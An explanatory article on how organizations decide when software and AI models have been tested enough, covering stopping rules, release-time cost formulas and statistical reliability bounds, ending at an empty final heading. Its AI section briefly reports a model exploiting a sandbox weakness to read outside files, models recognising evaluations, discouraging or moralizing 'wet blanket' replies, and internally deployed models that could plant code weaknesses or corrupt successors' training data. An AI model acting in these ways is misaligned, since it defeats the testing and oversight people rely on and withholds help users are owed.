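# How organizations decide how much testing is enough before release

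## What does it mean to have tested enough?

Software testing means running and examining a program to find where it fails. It has no natural end because testers can always try another input. Someone in the organization therefore has to make a release decision, which is the choice to make a product available to a wider group of users, inside or outside the organization. Companies that develop AI models face the same choice with each new model.

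Suppose a team has spent a month testing a payroll program. The testers found a dozen problems in the first week and one in the last, and the programmers fixed all of them. The team can release the program today, with whatever problems nobody has found, or test for another week. The extra week would mean paying five more days of salaries and making the customer wait. Its benefit is much less clear. The testers might find a mistake that underpays part-time workers every February. They might also find nothing and still not know whether any problems remain.

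ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), the entry-level text of an international board that certifies software testers, lists informing decisions, such as whether to release, among the objectives of testing. If the purpose is to inform that decision, a team has tested enough when further results would be unlikely to change it, or would cost more than a better decision is worth. How much testing that takes depends on the stakes, so a month may be more than enough for a photo filter but dangerously short for a pacemaker.

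### Why nobody can test everything

Testing every possible input would be enough, but it can take too long. If a function accepts two 32-bit whole numbers, each number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 18 quintillion. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 585 years. Trail of Bits' *64 bits ought to be enough for anybody* (2019) notes that many machines can share a simple search of this kind. A thousand machines, each working at that rate, would finish in about seven months.

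Each extra bit of input doubles the number of combinations that an exhaustive test must cover. In a programming lecture at the University of Illinois, Lumetta (2018) told students that the 64-bit adder in an ordinary laptop has 2^129 possible input combinations, which would take more than 2 × 10^21 years to test at ten billion a second. An adder is also among the simplest components. Many programs respond to earlier events too, so testing them exhaustively would mean trying every order of events.

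Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a machine at his university that could multiply two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing all 2^54 of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform practically none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

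Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a sealed box, and ideally to prove the program correct. But Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, the written account of what it should do. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, a program that has been proved correct may still do the wrong thing.

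Testers therefore have to sample. Sampling works less well for software than for many physical things. An engineer can load a bridge at a few critical points and infer how it will behave in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software can give the right answer for 999 and the wrong one for 1,000. Böhme takes this contrast from the computer scientist John Rushby and thinks that statistics can partly overcome the problem, though no sample can provide a guarantee.

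### Faults, failures and residual risk

A fault is a defect in the product, whether or not it has caused trouble. A failure occurs when the product behaves wrongly, in use or in a test. In the ISTQB account, a person's mistake leaves a fault in the product, and the fault may then lead to a failure. Some faults cause a failure every time the faulty code runs, others do so only in particular circumstances, and some never do. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until it produces an error inside the system, and active once it does. The February fault in the payroll program is dormant for eleven months of the year, so a team that tests in June may never see it.

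A count of faults is therefore a poor guide to danger. The release decision should rest on residual risk, which is the likelihood of the failures that remain when testing stops and the loss they would cause. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) explains that risk is usually quantified by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by the loss it would cause. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million is equal to a certain loss of $1,000. The paper also describes a principle from safety-critical engineering that residual risk should be "as low as reasonably practical", which implies that some risk will remain.

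A product can also fail with no fault in its code. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification describes the job badly. If a payroll specification misstates the overtime rule, a program that follows it exactly will still pay people the wrong amount.

### Releasing too early and releasing too late

An organization can release a product too early or too late. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) lists the usual consequences of each. If the release is too early, the developer may spend a long time fixing faults in a product that people already use, and may lose their goodwill. If it is too late, the developer pays penalties and loses revenue.

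That list is incomplete because it includes only losses to the developer. When a payroll program fails, the underpaid worker is the first to lose. Complaints, lawsuits and cancelled contracts pass some of that loss back to the developer, but not all of it. A late release also harms users, who wait longer for something useful and, if the release contains a security fix, stay exposed in the meantime. Still, the salaries, lost sales and rival's head start that result from a delay all affect the developer, and quickly.

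An AI model can harm many people who had no say in how much it was tested. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the AI models trained with the most computing power, defines catastrophic risk partly by its scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The victims may never have used the model or heard of the company. An organization that considers only its own losses will tend to stop testing sooner than one that considers everyone's, unless the law or its reputation gives it enough reason to continue.

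### Four kinds of stopping rule

A stopping rule, which testers often call an exit criterion, is a condition that ends testing once it is met. Most stopping rules fall into four kinds, all familiar from outside software.

Under a deadline rule, testing ends when the time or money runs out. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't show what state the product is in. ISTQB still accepts it as a valid way to stop, even when the team has met none of its other criteria, provided the stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the risk of going live.

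A software team follows a completion rule when it stops testing because it has run all the tests it planned. The value of this rule depends on who planned the tests and what they thought to include. It also declines as the team reuses the same tests, because they become worse at finding new faults.

An evidence rule ends testing when some measurement reaches a target. The measurement may be the rate at which tests find new faults, since a slowing rate is evidence that few are left. It may also be the number of faults still open, or coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have exercised. A coverage target can mislead, because tests can execute every statement in a program and still miss a division that fails only when the divisor is zero. Other measurements are statistical. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) proposes estimating the total size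 of the remaining bugs, not just their number, and stopping once the estimate falls below a threshold that someone has to choose in advance.

The cost rule ends testing when another day of it would cost more than it saves. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) credits Dalal and Mallows with posing the problem this way in 1988, as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the expected loss from the faults that remain. This is the only one of the four rules that directly addresses the payroll team's dilemma. It is also the most demanding, because the team has to estimate losses from faults it has not found.

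Organizations can mix these rules, and some have none that they could write down. *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey* (2014) offered respondents six criteria for ending testing. Five were deadline, completion or evidence rules, and the sixth was "informal". None was a cost rule, though respondents could add their own criteria. Informal stopping also happens when the stakes are high. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose main product was a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs to find security holes. Certifiers could use it on medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was allowable, so the individual security researcher decided, mostly from experience.

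### What differs for an AI model

A tester can work out by hand what a payroll program should pay each worker, because tax law and the employment contract determine the amount. The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents have no full specification of this kind. If a user asks whether to leave a job, many replies are acceptable, many are bad, and nobody has listed either sort. Software testers call a milder form of this difficulty the oracle problem, meaning the difficulty of knowing what counts as correct. Böhme gives the examples of a book recommendation and a satellite position that is a few metres off. With an AI model, the difficulty affects most of what the model does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones, slightly more often than an earlier model, but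 deciding which replies fit that description takes judgment.

The same prompt can also give different answers, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Ordinary software has a similar problem with flaky tests, which may pass nine times out of ten and then fail for no obvious reason. These are mostly a nuisance, and Böhme suggests removing one form of flakiness by restoring the same starting state before each run. In an AI model, variation is part of how the product works, so one passed test means little and testers have to estimate how often failures occur. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported one class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At a million outputs a day, that rate would still allow up to a hundred such actions daily.

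Repairing a model also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer can usually trace a payroll failure to particular lines of code and correct them, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, so there is seldom a line to correct. When Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, it dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It left the fix in training to later releases. A developer can therefore release a model with a known weakness after compensating for it outside the model.

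The largest difference is that testers look for dangerous abilities as well as faults, so a strong performance can be a cause for concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful use, even though nothing in the model had malfunctioned. Tests that find no dangerous ability are harder to interpret than tests that find no faults, because the model may have the ability but not show it unless testers prompt it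 well.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but the finding weakens an assumption behind nearly all testing, that a product behaves the same way in tests as it will in use.

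Testers of AI models work on checkpoints, versions of a model saved during or after training. If training continues after a test, the released model is a later checkpoint than the one tested, and the results may no longer hold. Developers describe their tests and results in a system card, a document they usually publish with the model. Some of the results come from outside organizations. The system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

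### Release as a series of steps

An AI model may have several release points, and the first is often internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. They explain that internal use can itself be dangerous because a model that does AI research inside the company may have access to the training systems. If the model is pursuing the wrong goals, or if someone has tampered with it, it could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

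The version a company uses internally may also differ from the one it later releases to the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often use "helpful-only" models for research, which are built to comply with any request. Tests of how reliably the public version refuses harmful requests show little about these helpful-only models.

California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but doesn't count giving it to an outside party mainly for evaluation. The law also requires large developers to publish how they review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". At OpenAI, the Astra results led to stricter isolation and to the encryption of checkpoints during development, as well as to safeguards for the public version.

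Developers can also release a model outside the company in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, ranging from fully closed systems to fully open ones, with gradual release, access over the internet and downloadable models in between. A developer can also set different levels of access for different abilities of the same model. OpenAI, for example, planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before widening access. While a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can keep testing it, restrict it or withdraw it. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, and a fault found later stays in every copy that its owner doesn't replace.

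## When does more testing cost more than it saves?

A fault usually costs less if the developer can patch it overnight than if it is in copies the developer can no longer reach. A team that follows the cost rule has to estimate these differences. A publisher that pays a proofreader by the hour has a similar problem. The proofreader finds many misprints in the first hour but few by the tenth, and eventually finding the next misprint costs more than leaving it in.

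The team also has to estimate how many faults remain, usually from how quickly it has found faults so far.

### Estimating the faults that remain

The classic economic rule for when to stop testing uses a reliability growth model, a statistical curve that predicts remaining faults from the rate at which testing has been finding them. *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979) proposed the curve this rule uses, treating fault discoveries as random events whose average rate falls as fewer faults remain.

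The curve depends on two numbers. The first, a, is the number of faults that testers would expect to find if they went on forever. The second, b, is the rate at which they find the remaining faults, so b = 0.05 means about 5% of them each day. If m(t) is the expected number of faults found by day t, then a - m(t) faults remain, and the pace of discovery is

dm/dt = b(a - m)

Testers start with no faults found, so m(0) = 0. The solution, which *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* also uses, is

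m(t) = a(1 - e^(-bt))

The number of faults that remain is therefore a × e^(-bt), which shrinks by the same proportion each day. If a = 200 and b = 0.05, testers find about ten faults on the first day, half of all the faults in the first 14 days, and half of the rest in the next 14.

### The best day to stop

Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the first analysis of release decisions in terms of costs and benefits, which appeared in 1980. It uses three costs: c1 for fixing a fault during testing, c2 for fixing one after release, and c3 for a day of testing. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), c3 can also include the cost of delivering late, such as sales lost to a rival. If users eventually run into every remaining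 fault, the total cost of releasing on day T is

C(T) = c1 × m(T) + c2 × (a - m(T)) + c3 × T

The cheapest release day follows from looking at one more day of testing. On that day testers find about b(a - m(T)) faults. Each find saves c2 - c1, because the company pays for a cheap repair instead of an expensive one. Another day is worth its price until the saving has fallen to the day's cost:

b × (a - m(T)) × (c2 - c1) = c3

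Dividing both sides by b(c2 - c1) gives the number of faults that remain at the best stopping time, c3/(b(c2 - c1)). Since the number remaining on day T is also a × e^(-bT), the best stopping time is

T* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 - c1)/c3)

Suppose that in the 200-fault program a fix costs $1,000 during testing and $10,000 after release, and that a day of testing costs $9,000. Testers find ten faults on the first day, which saves $90,000, ten times the day's cost. By day 46 only 20 faults remain, so testers find about one a day, and the $9,000 saved only covers the cost of the day. If the company releases the program at that point, its total bill is about $794,000, compared with $2 million if it had released the program untested.

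| Change to the example | Best stopping time | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 days | 20 |
| A day of testing costs twice as much (c3 = $18,000) | 32 days | 40 |
| A late fix costs 100 times as much extra (c2 - c1 = $900,000) | 138 days | 0.2 |
| The program starts with twice as many faults (a = 400) | 60 days | 20 |
| Testers find faults twice as fast (b = 0.1) | 30 days | 10 |

If the daily cost of delay doubles, the company minimizes its costs by stopping testing two weeks earlier, and the same program reaches customers with twice as many faults.

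The extra cost of a late fix might be a hundred times higher for a medical device than for an office program, but that difference only triples the testing time. Each further 14 days of testing halves the number of remaining faults, so even a very strict target is affordable if faults keep falling at that rate. An average of 0.2 remaining faults means roughly an 18% chance that at least one remains.

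The number of faults at the start, a, affects how long testing takes but not how many faults remain at release. A badly written program takes longer to test than a better one, but both are released with 20 faults. Improving the tests shortens testing and leaves fewer faults. Huang and Lyu therefore add the price of new testing tools to the cost formula, and count a tool as worthwhile if finding the extra faults saves more than the tool costs.

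The formula can also give a stopping time of zero. In the example, if a day of testing cost more than $90,000, even the first day would lose money, and releasing the program untested would be cheapest. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* describes this case and its opposite, in which late fixes cost so much relative to the system's usefulness that it is better not to use the system at all.

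Missing the best day to stop testing by two weeks would raise the company's costs only slightly, by about 7% if it stops early and about 4% if it stops late. But stopping two weeks early would also double the number of faults that reach customers.

### Adding a reliability floor

Releasing when total cost is lowest may leave more faults than customers will tolerate. If users use the program as intensively as the testers did, the 20 remaining faults would cause about one failure on the first day after release. Under the Goel-Okumoto model, the probability of no failure in the first x days after release is e^(-(m(T+x) - m(T))), which is about 38% for the first day.

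Yamada and Osaki (1985), in *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, dealt with this by minimizing cost subject to a reliability requirement. In the example, the team would work out the cheapest release day and the day the program becomes reliable enough, then release on the later of the two. If the company requires a 90% chance of a failure-free first day, testing has to last about 91 days and leave only about two faults. This requirement adds about $240,000 to the total cost, bringing it to about $1.03 million.

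A floor also implies a value for avoiding a failure. Stopping at 91 days would be the cheapest choice only if a late fix cost about $83,000 more than an early one, instead of $9,000. The manager has probably set the floor too high if that figure seems absurd, or underestimated c2 if it seems reasonable.

In *Bicriterion Release Policy for Exponential Software Reliability Growth Model*, Kapur, Agarwala and Garg (1994) added a budget limit and treated the earlier rules, based on cost alone or reliability alone, as special cases. The budget limit can conflict with the reliability floor. With a budget of $900,000, the company in the example could not reach its 90% floor, so it would have to find more money or accept a less reliable program.

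Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, suggest using costs to set the target failure rate. More reliable software costs more to test but less to support, so they would choose the failure rate that minimizes the total of both costs over the product's life. They would also discuss the target with customers before development starts, since customers who want higher reliability will pay for the extra testing in the product's price.

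### Updating the decision as faults arrive

So far the team has needed a value for a, the total number of faults, which it can't know in advance. Dalal and Mallows (1988) replaced a with the number of faults already found, which the team can count. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short exposition with the same title as their paper, sets out the simplest version of their method.

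Suppose that each fault has the same chance of discovery per day, μ, and that testers have found k faults by day t. The best estimate of the number still to find is k/(e^(μt) - 1). Let f be the cost of a day of testing and c the extra cost of a late fix. The team stops as soon as

(f/c) × (e^(μt) - 1)/μ ≥ k

Testing can stop on the day the estimated number of remaining faults falls to f/(cμ), which is c3/(b(c2 - c1)) in the earlier notation. The target is the same as before, but the date now depends on how many faults testing finds. In the 200-fault example, the target is 20. A team that has found 180 faults by day 46 should expect 20 more and can stop. A team that has found 300 by then should expect about 33 more and would probably need another ten days. If the program had only 100 faults to begin with, the team would stop around day 32.

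The 2016 exposition applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults, where a day of testing costs as much as finding five faults early saves. The rule ends testing after 82 days, with 989 faults found and an estimated 261 remaining, which is the correct number. This shows that the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence about real projects because the simulated faults appeared just as the model assumes. The discovery rate was also estimated from the whole data series, including data from after day 82 that a team deciding that day would not have had.

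The 1988 rule assumes the discovery rate is known. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows called this a "crucial assumption". It is reasonable when the same groups keep developing and testing similar modules, because the rate is then known from past projects. For other cases, they offered versions of the rule that estimate the rate during testing, including one for a rate that changes smoothly over time. They illustrated these versions with data from a large telecommunications system, using plots that would let a manager follow the decision.

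In *Determining the cost of a stop-test decision* (1993), Ehrlich, Prasanna and colleagues combined the same ingredients in a procedure for working projects. During system test, when testers run the whole product, they recorded each failure and how long the program had run. They chose a growth model, fitted it to these data at several points during the test, and put the estimates into an economic model of what it would cost to stop at each level of reliability. They judged the benefits well worth the cost of the analysis. The procedure is practical for managers because it shows what stopping now would cost, as well as a recommended date.

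### How well do the assumptions hold?

Everything above depends on a steady rate of discovery, but some faults are much easier to find than others. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later repairs improve the program less than early ones. Musa and Ackerman describe a second curve for this case, on which discoveries slow down but never stop. The choice of curve can affect the stopping time more than any of the costs. Both curves can start at ten faults a day and reach 126 faults on day 20, but with the costs in the example, the first gives a stopping time of 46 days and the second about 133. With only its first three weeks of data, a team would struggle to tell which curve fits better.

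Calendar time is also an unreliable measure of testing, because testers work harder in some weeks than in others. A week with few failures may only mean that nobody ran many tests. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared processor time, calendar days and the number of test cases as measures of testing at the computer maker Tandem, and only processor time gave credible results. To apply the economic rule, an organization therefore has to convert hours of processor time into days of salaries and delay.

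Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, call the assumption that code is frozen during testing "usually unwarranted", since developers may deliver new parts of a system while testers work on the old ones. Each delivery can bring new faults, which makes a curve fitted to last month's code too optimistic. Their stopping framework allows for such changes.

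Huang and Lyu list perfect repair among the standard assumptions, meaning that programmers correct each fault at once, in negligible time, without introducing another. Real repairs often go wrong. If one repair in five added a new fault as hard to find as the old ones, the best stopping time in the example would rise from 46 days to about 58. The 2016 exposition suggests a model in which each discovery can trigger further discoveries, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks.

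The basic formula also gives every fault the same cost. Suppose that two of the 200 faults would cost $1 million each and the rest $10,000 each. The average cost of a late fix is then $19,900, and the best stopping time is about 61 days. At that point there is still a 9% chance that at least one of the million-dollar faults remains. A large company might accept that chance, but a million-dollar fault could ruin a small one, and a formula that minimizes average cost gives both companies the same stopping time. The chance would be higher if the expensive faults were harder to find, like the payroll fault that appears only in February.

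One response is the size-based threshold from *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling*. Another, from *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing*, is to predict failures instead of counting faults, using the system's expected reliability, the number of units in the field and how much people will use them. Predicted failures come closer to what the company will pay for, since a fault in a million phones can cause far more failures than the same fault in ten.

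Finally, the team has to know its costs. Doubling or halving a cost ratio moves the release date by only 14 days in the simple formula, but more elaborate rules can be far more sensitive to such errors. In *A Sequential Software Release Policy*, Chang (2004) recalculated the release date after every failure and tried the rule on a published set of failure data under five combinations of costs and conditions. Four led to release before the seventh failure. The fifth differed from one of these only in that testing time cost a tenth as much, and it delayed release until after the 52nd failure.

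### Do the formulas work in practice?

According to *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts*, researchers have proposed so many models for estimating reliability, numbering in the hundreds, that developers find it harder to choose one. There are also many formulas for deciding when to release, but Nagaraju and Fiondella found in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model* that most are "either unused or untested". Many researchers fit a model to the complete record of a finished project and then calculate when testing should have stopped, but a manager in the middle of a project doesn't have a complete record.

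Nagaraju and Fiondella tested what would happen if a manager used the Goel-Okumoto formula as the data came in. They took a real record of 397 faults and set the costs at $100 for an early fix, $15,000 for a late one and $20 for each unit of testing time. With hindsight, the cheapest time to release was at about 79,400 time units, which would have cost $1.92 million. Even with the complete record, the formula gave a release time of about 60,100 units, which would have cost 4% more than the minimum.

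For the online version, they refitted the model every 500 units. The first signal to release came far too early, at 30,500 units, and a manager who followed it would have paid 21% more than necessary. The reported costs imply that about 112 of the 397 faults would have reached users, compared with about 20 at the best release time, so users would have fared much worse than the 21% suggests. Waiting reduced the excess cost to about 5% after 20 more updates and to 0.3% by the 42nd step.

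The practical lesson is to wait until the model has recommended release several times in a row, rather than act on the first recommendation. How many times is unclear, because the 42nd step could be identified as nearly ideal only in hindsight. The analysis also relied on a single data set and on the assumption that its 397 faults were all the program contained.

Wood's results at Tandem are more encouraging about one part of the calculation, the number of remaining faults. He compared predictions from test data with the serious faults found in the first year after release. The model predicted 33 faults for the first release, and customers found 34. It predicted 33 for the second and third releases together, and customers found 28. For the fourth, it predicted 10 and they found 9. Goel and Okumoto's simple exponential curve did better than eight other models. But Wood had to adjust the data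 or the method for each release, and a method adjusted this way can fit past releases better than it will predict the next. He still regarded the work as experimental.

### Is a late fix really so expensive?

The formula depends on a gap between c1 and c2. Huang and Lyu, citing the software engineer Barry Boehm, put the cost of a late fix at about ten times that of an early one. *Optimal software release policies under increasing error correction cost* (1989) goes further and assumes that a correction gets steadily more expensive over time. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) traces the idea of rising costs back to 1976, and found in small surveys that both practitioners and researchers believed it strongly. The evidence was weaker than this belief suggests. One compilation cited nine sources for the rising cost, but four were fictitious examples and only one used real project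 data.

The same paper then tested the idea on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time to the minute and record when each fault entered the product and when they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent in each review or test by the number of faults removed there, which gave the average time to find a fault, fix it and check the fix. They then compared faults that entered at the same stage but were removed at different ones.

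One study found no consistent rise in the time needed to fix faults found at later stages, although older literature had reported increases of 37 to 250 times. Coding faults took a median of 10 minutes to fix in code review, 13 in system test and 16 in acceptance test, where users try the product. Faults in the requirements took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system test, but the times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant. The one exception was faults from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix in unit test, the test of individual components, as in the first review.

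These were mostly small projects, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months. The method is also designed to catch problems early. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, and the analysis did not account for how serious each fault was. A large system with a tangled design might still show the old pattern.

For the release decision, the most important limitation is that the data stop before delivery. The researchers argue that the older studies reported steep increases even before that point, so finding none in their own data counts against the general theory. That is a fair reply to those studies, but the data don't measure what a fix costs once customers have the product.

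The cost of a late fix, c2, includes the programmers' time to find, repair and check the fault, the cost of getting the repair to every user, and the harm the failure does in the meantime. The cost of getting the repair to users depends on how easily the company can patch its product. Data from the 171 projects cast doubt on the belief that the programmers' time grows steeply with delay, but contain no evidence about the other parts.

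Those other parts largely determine the formula's result. Suppose a fix after release took 60% more labour than one during testing, the same ratio as between code review and acceptance test, and failures did no other harm. In the example, c2 would be $1,600 instead of $10,000. The first day of testing would save $6,000 and cost $9,000, so the company would do best to release the program untested. The economic case for testing therefore depends mainly on the harm that failures do, which is harder to measure than programmers' hours.

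When to stop testing also depends on whose costs the company counts. Suppose that each failure costs users another $9,000 that the company never pays. The company would stop after 46 days, with 20 faults left, if it counted only its own costs, but would test for 60 days and leave ten if it also counted its users' costs.

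## What does a clean test run prove?

A test run with no failures is evidence only against failure rates high enough to have made such a run unlikely. For example, a payroll program that gets one payslip in 1,000 wrong still has a 61% chance of getting 500 in a row right. A longer clean run is evidence against lower failure rates.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the program gets each payslip wrong with probability p. It gets one right with probability 1 - p, and n in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. To claim 95% confidence, a team looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

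(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out a failure rate of p or higher:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 - p)

For small p, ln(1 - p) is almost exactly -p, and ln(0.05) is about -3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n clean tests, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Claim about failures | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
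|---|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

More confidence is fairly cheap, but a claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many tests.

A good product can also fail a test that allows no failures. A program that fails on one in 100,000 payslips has a tenth of the target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. If the team instead plans about 47,400 tests and allows one failure, a pass supports the same claim, and the good program would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%.

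### Laplace's rule of succession

After n clean tests, the chance that the next one will fail is 1/(n + 2), according to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After 30,000 clean tests, that is about 1 in 30,000, a third of the figure from the rule of three. Laplace's figure is lower because it is an average over all the failure rates that remain possible, while the rule of three gives an upper limit.

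To take that average, Laplace needed a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each failure rate is before any testing. His rule uses a prior in which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean tests, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 - p)^n, and the weighted average is 1/(n + 2).

With no tests, the formula puts the chance of failure at one half, as if an untested program would get half of all payslips wrong. That is too pessimistic for most professional software. The prior also assigns zero probability to the program never failing. As a result, after 30,000 clean tests, the formula gives only about an even chance that the next 30,000 will all be clean.

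### What the bound assumes

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the conditions for drawing conclusions from a clean test run. Each input must appear in the tests as often as it would in real use. One result must not affect another, the product must not change during testing, and whoever judges the results must do so correctly.

Breaking any of these conditions can make the calculated limit far too low. If all 30,000 payslips are for June, the run can't reveal the February fault. If they are 300 different payslips repeated 100 times each, a program that always treats the same payslip the same way has passed only 300 different tests, which supports a limit of about 1 in 100. If the checker misses half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one.

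Much testing isn't meant to match real use. Zhao compares searching for faults to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. A clean run on difficult inputs is encouraging, but testers can't estimate a failure rate from it unless they know how often users meet such inputs and correct for the difference.

Finding and fixing many faults may not improve reliability much. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

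### The limits on proving very high reliability

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a team would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners, although it formally excludes software faults. They don't think the requirement is excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

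Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take about 114 years. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

They then examine several ways around the problem, including running the tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time between inputs to skip.

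Another approach is to fit a reliability growth model and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs, assuming that the fitted curve would hold down to the required failure rate. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently of one another, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But different programmers can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at this level, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

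Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the diminishing returns of testing. Testers of a command and control system had seen 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, when a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th failure, total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure had less than quadrupled. Because repairs can also go wrong, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in one except another long run without a failure.

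### Can evidence about the design make up the difference?

Engineers can judge a flight computer by more than its tests. They also know how simple the design is, which parts they have proved correct, and how similar systems have performed. Including this evidence in a prior can replace a good deal of testing.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, from the design, that a system has no dangerous fault. If it has one, they expect the fault to cause a failure once in 10,000 uses. After 30,000 clean tests, the probability that the fault exists falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Engineers who were only 50% sure at the start would need about 52,000 clean tests to reach 0.6%, so the design evidence replaces about 22,000 tests.

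A clean run is much weaker evidence when the suspected fault would very rarely cause a failure. If the fault would cause one failure in a billion hours, a year of testing will almost certainly be clean whether or not the fault exists. After the year, the engineers would still put the chance that the fault exists at about 10%. Their confidence in the system would come almost entirely from the design argument, which the test would barely have checked.

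Littlewood and Strigini therefore conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to solve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for validating the most critical systems, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

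An organization can also reduce what it has to prove, because how reliable a computer must be depends on the system around it. If an independent backup catches 99 of every 100 failures, the computer can fail 100 times as often without the whole system failing more often. For the billion-hour requirement, this cuts the test from 340,000 years to 3,400.

### Testing as species discovery

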